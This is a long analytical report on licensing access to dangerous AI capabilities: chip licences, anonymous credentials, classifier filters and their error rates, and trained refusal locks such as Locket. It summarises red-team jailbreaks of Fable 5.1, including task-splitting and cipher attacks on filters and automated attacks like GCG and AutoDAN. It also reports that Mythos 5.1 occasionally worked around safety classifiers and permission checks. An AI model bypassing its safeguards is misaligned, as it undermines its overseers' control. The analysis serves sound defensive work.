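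The companies have less direct evidence about organisations than about individuals. Under the June rule, an organisation could instead attest that its own login system resisted phishing. Anthropic likewise asks applicants for its two upper tiers to attest to phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and other measures. OpenAI can check the model of an independent researcher's security key, but for a large firm the issuer may have only an administrator's statement. Firms have security departments to carry out these measures, but they also have many more logins to attack.

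### A signed licence that works offline

Some computers have no internet connection, often for security reasons, so they can't look up a licence in an online database. Researchers have developed offline licence checks in most detail for AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that runs only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. This is meant to make stolen and smuggled chips useless and to let governments stop dangerous training runs. The design builds on proposals by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues.

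Petrie's licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and the ID of the licence itself. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in its firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, and the manufacturer signs the firmware so that the owner can't swap in a different key. The chip then works through these steps:

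1. At start-up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the chip ID is its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature is valid.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
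5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.

The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz would use up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would need more than half a million licences a year. Petrie expects most of this work to be automatic. An owner of disconnected chips would collect their IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a website, and load the files it sent back.

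A date would be a more natural limit than a number of cycles, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Every AI chip can already count its own cycles. Most also have several internal clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

### Attacks on the offline licence

The owner has the chip, the licence and plenty of time, so each field in the file has to block some form of cheating.

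Each licence ID must be higher than the last, which stops an owner from reusing a licence, but only if the owner can't erase the chip's record of the last ID. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save an old copy and restore it later, even if the record is signed. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny links in the chip that can change state only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuses. If each licence uses one, a chip with 100 to spare can accept 100 licences, less than two years' supply at one a week. In the basic design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance when it powers off, so every restart requires a new licence.

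The regulator could issue longer licences to save fuses. To make 100 fuses last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days, and the regulator would have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that each one generate a random number at start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. The owner can't reuse an old signature because it won't match the new number, but has to contact the regulator after every restart.

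A licence that includes a chip's unique ID works only on that chip, provided the owner cannot change the ID. Without the ID, the owner could use copies of one licence on thousands of chips. A chip that has no ID could generate a random one and store it in secure memory.

Because the licences have no expiry date, an owner could stockpile them and keep running the chips after the regulator had stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant new licences only after the chips send signed reports showing that they have used their existing ones. Revoking a licence in this system means not renewing it, so how long revocation takes to have effect depends on how much unused allowance the owner has.

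A leaked signing key would be the most serious failure, since a thief could write unlimited licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge a licence. Recovering from a leak would be harder, because the chips check signatures against a key in their firmware. The manufacturer would have to release new firmware, and owners who wanted to use forged licences would have no reason to install it.

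An owner could also attack the chip directly. Older firmware might have no licensing, so the chip needs a one-way counter that blocks earlier versions. To stop owners tampering with the wires that feed the meter, the chip can compare several readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they differ. Petrie accepts that firmware alone cannot stop a determined physical attack, but argues that such attacks need expensive equipment and are hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

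That argument works for large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It is much weaker for controlling the use of a finished model, because an attacker may need only a few machines and can work on each one by hand.

Petrie estimated that existing chips could run this kind of firmware within a year, and public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the main security features. More than two years later, offline licensing for AI chips is still a proposal. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) called the research "nascent" and left basic design choices open, including what to meter and how much each licence should allow. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (September 2025) included offline licensing in a plan for an international pause on large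 training runs. They acknowledged that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, were not ready to deploy.

Policymakers have moved faster on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centres track their chips. A location check can reveal a smuggled chip but does not by itself stop the chip from working.

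### What a feature licence would have to add

Petrie's licence meters computation and does not cover model features. A chip with a week's allowance can be used to fold proteins, answer customers' questions or write exploits until the allowance runs out. Petrie expects this design to be easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its chips in 2021, because those limits had to distinguish mining from other work.

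O'Gara and colleagues list several other meters that reveal a little more, including one that measures the volume of data passing between chips, which is a sign of work spread across many of them. But a chip does the same kinds of arithmetic whether the model is writing a patch or an exploit for the same flaw, so none of these meters could distinguish the two.

A signed licence for a feature would therefore need more fields:

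| Field | Petrie's chip licence | A licence for a model feature |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | One chip | A person, organisation or machine |
| Model | None | The model and its version |
| Capability | None | A named capability or access tier |
| Limit | Clock cycles | An expiry date, perhaps with a limit on use |
| Licence ID | Prevents reuse | Also lets the issuer list withdrawn licences |
| Signature | The regulator's | The issuer's |

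The model version matters because the same capability is more dangerous in a stronger model, and OpenAI's Blue tier already excludes the newest models. A signed file that listed only "defensive cybersecurity" would apply to every later model that accepted it. The file could identify the version by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights. Any retraining changes the hash, so a holder with a legitimate reason to adapt the model would need a new licence.

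Expiry matters more offline, because an issuer can't reach a disconnected machine to cancel its licence. A one-year licence leaves a dishonest holder with up to a year of use, but a one-day licence requires the machine to connect every day. Checking the expiry date also requires a trustworthy clock. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks, secure memory and a secure power source among the components that hardware mechanisms may require.

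The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Intel required customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of its chips. Chip designers can build such functions to switch on and off separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate switch for exploit writing. Even a correctly signed licence is useless without a way to turn that ability on and off.

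### Proving a permission without giving a name

All of these designs identify the licence holder, or at least the machine, to the checker. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that require banks to identify their customers, and points out that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account.

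One objection to a licensing scheme is that it creates a sensitive record of legitimate work. A provider may hold a researcher's passport details, employer's name and questions about unfixed flaws. A hacker would want those files, and so might a government whose spyware the researcher was studying. Researchers who worry about this may avoid the licensed model or certain subjects. O'Gara and colleagues similarly warn that governments could use hardware controls on chips to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

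By default, Anthropic's programme relies on retained data and human review of automated safety flags. Customers who are already exempt from retention can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. These options reduce how much data Anthropic stores, but it still knows which organisation is making each request.

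Cryptography can let users prove they have permission without revealing their name. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials standard in May 2025. Under this standard, an issuer signs a set of claims about a holder, who keeps the file and presents it to whoever needs to check it. For AI access, a professional body could certify that someone is a qualified penetration tester, and the AI company would verify the body's signature without collecting a passport.

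Selective disclosure lets the holder show only some of the claims in a licence. In one common method, the issuer combines each claim with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove a qualification, the holder reveals that claim and its random number, and the checker confirms that they produce one of the signed hashes. The holder's name appears only as a hash, and the random number used with it stops the checker from finding the name by guessing. But the checker sees the same signature every time, so it can link the holder's visits. More advanced schemes avoid this by creating a fresh proof for each visit.

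With blind signatures, even the issuer cannot recognise the credential later. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed them in the early 1980s. In a version based on RSA, a widely used signature method, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d. The holder chooses a token t and a random number r, and sends the issuer t × r^e mod N. The issuer checks that the holder is approved and raises this value to the power d, which gives t^d × r mod N. The holder divides out r to get t^d, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. Real systems hash and pad the token first. When the holder later uses the token, the issuer can verify its own signature and check that nobody has used the token before, but it cannot tell which holder received it.

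The provider can't read the token while signing it, so it can't write a capability such as "exploit development" into it. It could instead use a different signing key for each tier and change the keys every week, so that the key would indicate the token's capability and expiry date. Each holder would then be anonymous only among the people who received tokens for the same tier in the same week, which might be a few dozen people in a small specialist tier.

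Companies already use anonymous tokens for ordinary AI services. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests from its devices, and the system accepts single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, also uses anonymous tokens to separate a user's identity from their request. In both systems, the token shows that the user may use the service, but not that anyone has vetted them for dangerous work.

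*ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, comes closer to a capability licence. It describes a way to pay for model use anonymously. A user makes one deposit, and each request then carries a proof that some deposit covers it, without revealing which. Users who exceed their permitted rate lose their anonymity and can lose the deposit. The provider can also destroy an optional second deposit if a request breaks its rules, but it cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations. This lets the provider punish users without knowing their names, but a deposit is a poor substitute for vetting because a well-funded criminal group could treat losing it as a business expense.

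### The price of anonymity

A provider that can't link a holder's requests loses much of its ability to notice misuse. Twenty questions about one company's network may be alarming together even if each looks harmless, but with single-use tokens the provider can't tell whether they came from one person or twenty. It can still block a bad request when it arrives, but it can't review that holder's earlier requests or know whose next batch of tokens to refuse.

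Revocation has the same difficulty. Some systems let a holder prove that their credential is not on a list of withdrawn ones, without revealing which credential it is. This works if the issuer learns from another source that a tester has lost their accreditation or gone to prison. It does not help when the only evidence of misuse is an anonymous request, because the issuer cannot tell which credential to put on the list. Issuing tokens in small batches that expire quickly limits the damage, but an unidentified holder can keep requesting new ones.

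These drawbacks are acceptable for an ordinary chatbot, where the provider mainly needs to know that somebody has paid, but they are hard to justify for exploit development or advanced virology, where one licence holder can do serious harm and the issuer starts with little evidence about the holder's intentions.

A pseudonym is a more promising compromise for those cases. A separate body would verify the applicant's identity and qualifications, and the AI company would see only a number. The number would stay the same at that company, so the company could connect the holder's requests, spot a pattern and ban the account. Software would calculate the number from the company's name and a secret tied to the holder's verified identity. A banned holder therefore couldn't get a new number, and two companies couldn't use the numbers to match their records. The vetting body would reveal the holder's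 name only under agreed conditions, such as a court order.

Somebody would have to run that body, and licence holders would have to trust it not to reveal their names too easily. The AI company would also still read the prompts, which can identify a user whatever credential they used. For example, a penetration tester might paste in a client's server addresses and a draft report with the firm's name at the top.

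## Filters and permissive model versions on the provider's servers

AI companies most often restrict capabilities with a filter on their own servers. A classifier checks the request, the answer or both for restricted content. If it finds any, the server looks up the user's licence and then answers normally, refuses, passes the request to a weaker model, or answers while recording the exchange in more detail.

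### Categories, checks and responses

In Wybitul's 2025 framework, the provider and outside experts set the rules for such a filter. They divide a sensitive field into content categories and decide what vetting each requires. In the example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an ID check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

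Official risk lists mostly rank whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for this purpose. Experts would have to break the handling of a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it and purifying it, and judge how often each part is used for harm. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are a precedent, since they list precursors as well as the weapons themselves. But Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that are also needed for harmless work.

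In this design the classifier checks the model's output, which helps catch restricted answers to innocent-looking questions. If the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If it is unsure, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before the user receives it. Users who repeatedly break the rules could face increasing restrictions.

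Wybitul argues that licensing can't make people worse off if a filter already refuses them, because they can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. That seems right, as long as the vetting keeps attackers out. But a provider might also want to restrict questions that its model currently answers, to stop people from assembling something dangerous out of harmless-looking parts. That would make legitimate users worse off, and how much this matters depends on how many of them there are.

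To estimate this, Wybitul used a dataset of one million anonymised conversations with Claude on the Free and Pro plans, grouped by topic. Topics whose labels contained terms such as "virus", "microb" or "immune" made up 0.85% of the total. Even a crude filter that required verification for every pathogen question would therefore affect fewer than one request in a hundred. The estimate is rough because some of the search terms, such as "neuro", match topics that have little to do with pathogens, and the data exclude companies and laboratories that use the model through the API. The burden would also fall unevenly, since a virologist would need verification for most of a day's work.

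A year later, in June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with an even broader filter. It diverted most biology and chemistry requests, along with cybersecurity requests and suspected attempts to train rival models on its answers. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is compatible with the estimate from Wybitul's method that all biology made up 2.98% of use, although the two figures count different things. Most biologists could not avoid the filter by getting verified, because Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of researchers at first.

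### Relaxing the filter or changing the model

Two safeguards usually apply to a restricted request. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and a filter outside the model blocks others. For a licensed user, a provider can therefore relax the filter without changing the model, or send the user's requests to a version trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's example of the exploit request compares three access levels and involves both methods. The filter can block an ordinary user's request and show a notice that the chat was flagged, or GPT‑5.5 itself can refuse. GPT‑5.5 gives a verified defender the exploit, but only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber accepts the follow-up request to run it against a live target. It built the tool and reported that the tool worked against a local test system.

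According to OpenAI, the second level differs from the first mainly in its classifier filters, which refuse fewer requests from approved defenders. The third level uses a different model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained primarily to be more permissive. OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT‑5.5 and did not expect it to score higher on every cybersecurity test.

Relaxing a filter is cheap and easy to reverse, and the provider can do it for a single workspace. But the model's own refusals still block some legitimate work. A permissive version removes many of those refusals, but the provider has to train, test and host another model. The permissive version is also a more attractive target for someone with a stolen login, because it relies mainly on the filter to prevent misuse.

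Anthropic relies on the filter. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. When Anthropic tested the model without those safeguards on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas, about 95% of its responses did not help with the harm. Mythos customers can therefore still get refusals that come from the model's training, and changing the filter will not remove them.

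Having a separate filter for each subject also lets Anthropic give users access to one capability at a time. Its June plan was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones. For cybersecurity partners, it removed only the cybersecurity safeguards.

When Fable's filter flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, usually answers instead, and the user receives a notice. For biology, Anthropic had switched to the newer Opus 5 by August. Honest users get some help, which is better than a refusal. Shah and colleagues listed this response in 2025 and noted that it also lets a developer study how malicious users behave. They attached two conditions: the weaker model must be unable to help with large-scale harm, and malicious users must not react to the switch. Anthropic's notice makes the second condition hard to meet, because an attacker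 learns immediately which wording triggered the filter. The first condition needs regular checking. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reported that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

### Paired models with and without a capability

Shah and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the developer keeps two models, Model[no-X] and Model[with-X], where X is the dual-use capability. Everyone could use Model[no-X], which the developer could make by unlearning or by leaving dual-use material out of the training data. Vetted users would reach Model[with-X] through a separate, secured connection. The alternative is to give everyone Model[with-X] and check permission only when a request requires X.

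Fable contains everything in Mythos, so the two follow the alternative even though they look like such a pair. GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber are separate models, but both can write exploits. The fallback to Opus comes closer to the paired design, because an unlicensed user gets the strong model for ordinary work and a model with less of X for restricted work.

A true Model[no-X] would have a large advantage, since a user who got past every filter still couldn't use X. However, in 2025 Shah and colleagues described completely removing a capability as technically elusive and warned that it might also damage useful abilities.

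### Why a third of flagged requests can be ordinary

A filter with a low error rate can still flag many ordinary requests, because ordinary requests far outnumber restricted ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 1% of them, or 10,000, are restricted. The filter catches 95% of these, or 9,500. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 ordinary requests, or 4,950. Of the 14,450 flagged requests, about 34% are ordinary.

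If a share p of requests is restricted, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of ordinary requests, the share of flagged requests that are ordinary is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp). This share rises as restricted requests become rarer. If only 0.1% of requests were restricted and the filter's error rates stayed the same, 84% of flagged requests would be ordinary.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more restricted requests and flags more ordinary ones. The figures below are invented, but they show the typical pattern:

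| Setting | Restricted requests caught | Restricted requests missed | Ordinary requests flagged | Ordinary share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 85%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 8,500 | 1,500 | 990 | 10% |
| Middle (95% and 0.5%) | 9,500 | 500 | 4,950 | 34% |
| Strict (99% and 2%) | 9,900 | 100 | 19,800 | 67% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 400 more restricted requests but also flags 14,850 more ordinary ones, or about 37 for each extra catch. No provider would accept that for a premium feature, but it might be reasonable for restricting help with a pathogen, particularly if the ordinary user gets a slightly weaker answer instead of a refusal.

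Licences help only some of these users. Suppose licence holders send 6,000 of the 10,000 restricted requests and 10,000 of the ordinary ones. At the middle setting, their licences let through 5,700 requests that the filter flagged correctly and 50 that it flagged by mistake. That leaves 8,700 flagged requests from everyone else, of which 4,900 (56%) are ordinary. Licensing therefore removes most of the correct flags but hardly any of the mistaken ones. A nurse whose question about a lab result trips the filter is unlikely to have a biology licence and shouldn't need one. Only a more accurate filter would help the nurse, and neither remedy addresses the 500 restricted requests that the filter missed.

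Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has two stages, which gives more accuracy for the money. Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small, fast detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block it, based partly on the probe's output.

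Hypothetically, a probe might flag 98% of restricted requests and 5% of ordinary ones. If the second model confirms 97% of the flagged restricted requests and 10% of the flagged ordinary ones, the whole system catches about 95% of restricted requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones, as in the example above. The second model, which is slower and more expensive, reads only about 6% of the traffic, but it cannot correct the probe's misses.

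### Measured errors

The 0.5% in the example is a real figure. According to Wybitul, Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic researchers described in 2025, wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. The published figures for the 2026 models are harder to compare. The 5% of sessions that triggered Fable 5's safeguards at launch included correct flags, mistakes, and requests that Anthropic deliberately blocked even though they were very probably harmless.

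Anthropic calls the last group a safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked so that users in other fields did not have to wait for a more precise filter. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

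The new classifier was a better tradeoff than moving a threshold, because Anthropic verified that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. But professional biologists, whom licences can help, did not benefit from the change. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for them.

Anthropic changed which cybersecurity tasks its filter blocks, for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Its filter also blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than the filter on the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking.

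Errors add up over long tasks. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, a coding agent that made 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one. Real errors cluster by subject, so the true figure would vary widely between tasks. Accumulated false flags may help explain a gap that paddo found in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and paddo attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

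Filters also make it harder for outsiders to measure a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because the service refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. This retention is the extra logging in Anthropic's scheme, and it applies to all users, licensed or not.

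### How well the filters resist attack

The figures so far describe users who aren't trying to fool the filter. On Anthropic's collection of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score, so the collection can no longer reveal weaknesses. Tests with determined attackers are more informative. In many of these tests, the attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful tasks.

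| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty participants | Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two days | Jailbreaks for single questions and for some multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable alone |
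| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to two questions |

The institute's result is the most worrying. SC Media reported that the institute's testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and had extended it to multi-step actions after about two days. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken does not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others. A criminal group can spend months looking for a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs obtained four exploits by dividing the work into innocent-looking requests and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps.

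Providers can patch a known attack quickly. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. When the models returned, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

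### The capability behind the filter

A filter blocks access to a capability but leaves it in the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but its filter triggers so consistently on such tasks that Anthropic puts its performance at nearly the level of Opus 4.8. The difference between the two products in cybersecurity depends entirely on the filter recognising what the user is asking for.

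A filter has to be fast because every user waits for it, so providers often use a smaller model than the one it guards. Wybitul points out that attackers can exploit this gap in ability. For example, they might write a request in a cipher that only the large model can decode, so the filter misses the request and the large model answers it.

A probe narrows the gap because it reads the large model's own activations, which contain some of what that model has computed. But it can detect only the patterns it was trained to find. Shah and colleagues recommend combining probes, classifiers and human reviewers, because they tend to fail on different inputs. Wybitul's more ambitious idea is to store the restricted knowledge in a separate module, so that anyone who avoided triggering the module would not get the knowledge either.

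The model itself can also bypass the filter. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with a few related behaviours, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

And a filter protects only the copy of the model that runs behind it. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos.

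## Refusal locks trained into the model

A provider can relax a filter for one customer, but the refusals a model learns in training apply to everyone. Mythos customers still encounter some of these refusals, and OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to reduce them. Researchers have looked for ways to make trained refusals depend on the user's licence, so that one model can serve both licensed and unlicensed users.

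### Password locks

The simplest design is a password lock, in which a developer fine-tunes a model to use a capability only when a secret phrase is in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to test whether safety evaluators could uncover abilities that a model was hiding. For programming, they started with a capable coding model of 7 billion weights and a much weaker model of 1 billion. They trained the capable model on prompts with the password followed by good solutions, and on prompts without it followed by the weak model's poor solutions. The finished model wrote good code when the prompt contained the password and bad code otherwise.

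Later designs refuse instead of giving bad answers. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) locked medical knowledge behind a key of ten random tokens (word fragments). The key goes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. They trained the model to prefer a detailed answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent. A version built on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, answered every question it was supposed to answer, and 99.67% of its answers were ones it was supposed to give. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

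An outsider can't realistically guess a ten-token key. Llama 2, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible keys of that length, and none of the wrong keys they tried worked. But a holder can email the key to someone else, and the model will respond to anyone who types it. This makes it a bearer credential, like an API key, but it is harder to replace because it is trained into the weights. To revoke one holder's licence, the provider would have to retrain the model and send everyone else a new key.

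The provider can prevent this kind of sharing by keeping the phrase secret and having its server insert it after checking the user's login. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) uses no phrase and instead randomly splits the less common tokens into two halves. A small model on the server rephrases every query, strongly favouring one half for experts and the other for the public, and the main model learns to answer sensitive questions only when the wording favours the experts' half. A strong model answered 89.2% of the original questions correctly and about 88.5% of the rephrased ones, so rephrasing did little damage. *Identity Lock* (2025) adds a password lock to models that companies fine-tune through an API, so that a thief with a leaked API key would also need the wake words that begin every valid prompt.

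Password locks work less well when each subject has its own password. In tests by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked this way did better without the password, and worse with it, than models with a single password. Retraining on examples from one subject often unlocked others too.

He and colleagues built a password lock that makes a model refuse requests, and found that locking one feature could severely damage others. After they locked mathematics in a Llama 3 model, its score for writing SQL, a language for querying databases, fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and its general-knowledge score fell from 0.67 to 0.06. In another model, adding a lock for SQL largely undid the mathematics lock, and accuracy in mathematics returned to 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the original model. A provider that wanted to sell ten features this way would have to retrain the model for each one and then check that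 the other nine still worked.

### One adapter for each locked feature

He and colleagues designed Locket to avoid these faults and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They based its design on four requirements for any lock: effective refusal, undamaged unlocked features, robustness and scale. (*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also called LOCKET, in which a key selects an adapter that either reveals or masks private data.)

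A password-locked model refuses until it receives a secret phrase. In Locket, the underlying model has every feature, and each adapter makes it refuse one. The server attaches an adapter for each feature the customer has not bought. Adding a feature requires training one new adapter, which has about 120 million weights, less than 2% of the model's total. The model contains no secret phrase for customers to extract, but they can still share a login.

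Using adapters to make the model refuse locked features works better for selling features than for safety. A capability that nobody has defined as a feature has no adapter to block it, so every user can use it. If a software fault stops the server from attaching adapters, every user also gets all the locked features. A password-locked model, by contrast, refuses when the password is missing.

To train an adapter for mathematics, He and colleagues take maths problems with their correct answers and pair each with a fixed refusal. For each problem, the training then goes through two steps:

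1. It searches for a small change, δ, to the model's internal activations that makes the correct answer as likely as possible and the refusal as unlikely as possible. A limit, ε, caps the size of the change.
2. It keeps that change in place and adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway.

The first step is needed because a jailbreak works by putting the model into an internal state in which it answers. Developers can't train on every possible jailbreak, so Locket trains on the worst internal state it can find within the limit ε. This is a strong test, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. A prompt might push the activations further than ε, or push them in layers other than the five that He and colleagues altered (the input layer and four others).

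Training against refusals alone would teach the model to refuse too much, so the quantity that training minimises has two parts:

L_lock = L_utility + L_robust

L_robust is low when the model refuses maths problems despite the change to its activations. L_utility is low when the model with the adapter makes nearly the same predictions as the original on ordinary conversations unrelated to any locked feature. L_utility measures this difference with the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

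### Merging several adapters

Each adapter adds a matrix of numbers to the weights in certain layers of the model. The server can lock several features by adding their matrices together, but each matrix pushes the model towards refusal, and the sum can make it refuse everything. He et al. saw models answer every prompt with a string of apologies. They tried eight standard merging methods on one model. Seven made it refuse nearly all requests for the feature that should have stayed unlocked, and the eighth left the locked features largely usable.

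Their own method limits the strength of the merged adapter. It measures strength by the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. For each layer, the ceiling is the largest norm of any single adapter multiplied by a factor τ, which is at most 1:

ceiling = τ × max(‖ΔW₁‖, ‖ΔW₂‖, …)

If the merged matrix has a norm above the ceiling, the server multiplies the whole matrix by the ceiling divided by that norm.

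Suppose that in one layer the mathematics adapter has a norm of 2, the SQL adapter has a norm of 3, and τ is 0.8. The ceiling is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The sum of the two adapters could have a norm anywhere between 1 and 5, depending on how closely their directions align. If the norm is 4, the server multiplies the merged matrix by 2.4 / 4 = 0.6, which reduces the norm to 2.4. If the norm is 2.2, the server doesn't change the matrix.

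The scaling weakens both adapters equally, reducing the mathematics adapter's norm to only 1.2. This does little harm if both adapters produce refusals in the same way, because they then reinforce each other. If they work differently, each lock is weaker than it would be alone. A high τ may cause the model to refuse paying customers, and a low one may let locked requests through.

### What Locket achieved

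He and colleagues tested three models: one specialised in mathematics, one in coding, and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The four features were competition mathematics, SQL, summarising conversations, and general knowledge. With every combination of one to four locks, the models scored zero on the locked features.

The loss of at most 7% on unlocked features is in percentage points. In the worst case, locking SQL and general knowledge lowered Llama's mathematics score from 0.28 to 0.21, so the model solved a quarter fewer problems. Most losses were much smaller, and some scores rose. Locket also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, where locking mathematics, SQL and summarising lowered the general knowledge score from 0.81 to 0.75.

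They then ran four kinds of automated attack on each lock, using 1,000 questions per feature. The ranges below cover all the models and features:

| Attack | Method | Success against password locks | Success against Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of answered questions | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG | Searches for strings of characters that make the model start to comply | 25–87% | 1–3% |
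| TAP | Has another model write and refine prompts | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Builds up a collection of strategies that have worked | 68–97% | 3–5% |

The gap is large, but the password locks were an easy target, since Greenblatt and colleagues had said they made no special effort to protect theirs against jailbreaks. The paper by He and colleagues also tests a password lock with an added defence called circuit breaking, which they say makes it more resistant to attack. This version still failed to hold several locks at once. With mathematics and SQL both locked, the model scored 0.38 in mathematics, almost as high as with no lock.

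Attaching adapters takes about a second when a customer logs in and does not slow the replies that follow. Running the system for many customers may be harder. A server usually processes several customers' requests together using one set of weights, but Locket changes those weights by adding the merged adapter. Customers with different licences would therefore need separate copies of the model or software that applies adapters to each request individually. He and colleagues suggest using existing serving software for this.

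The locks became less reliable as more features were locked. He et al. made law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy separate features of the mathematics model and locked features one after another. The first five locks worked almost perfectly. With six features locked, the model scored 0.09 in law, 0.12 in history and 0.08 in psychology, all of which should have been zero. With seven locked, the score in philosophy, the only feature still unlocked, fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

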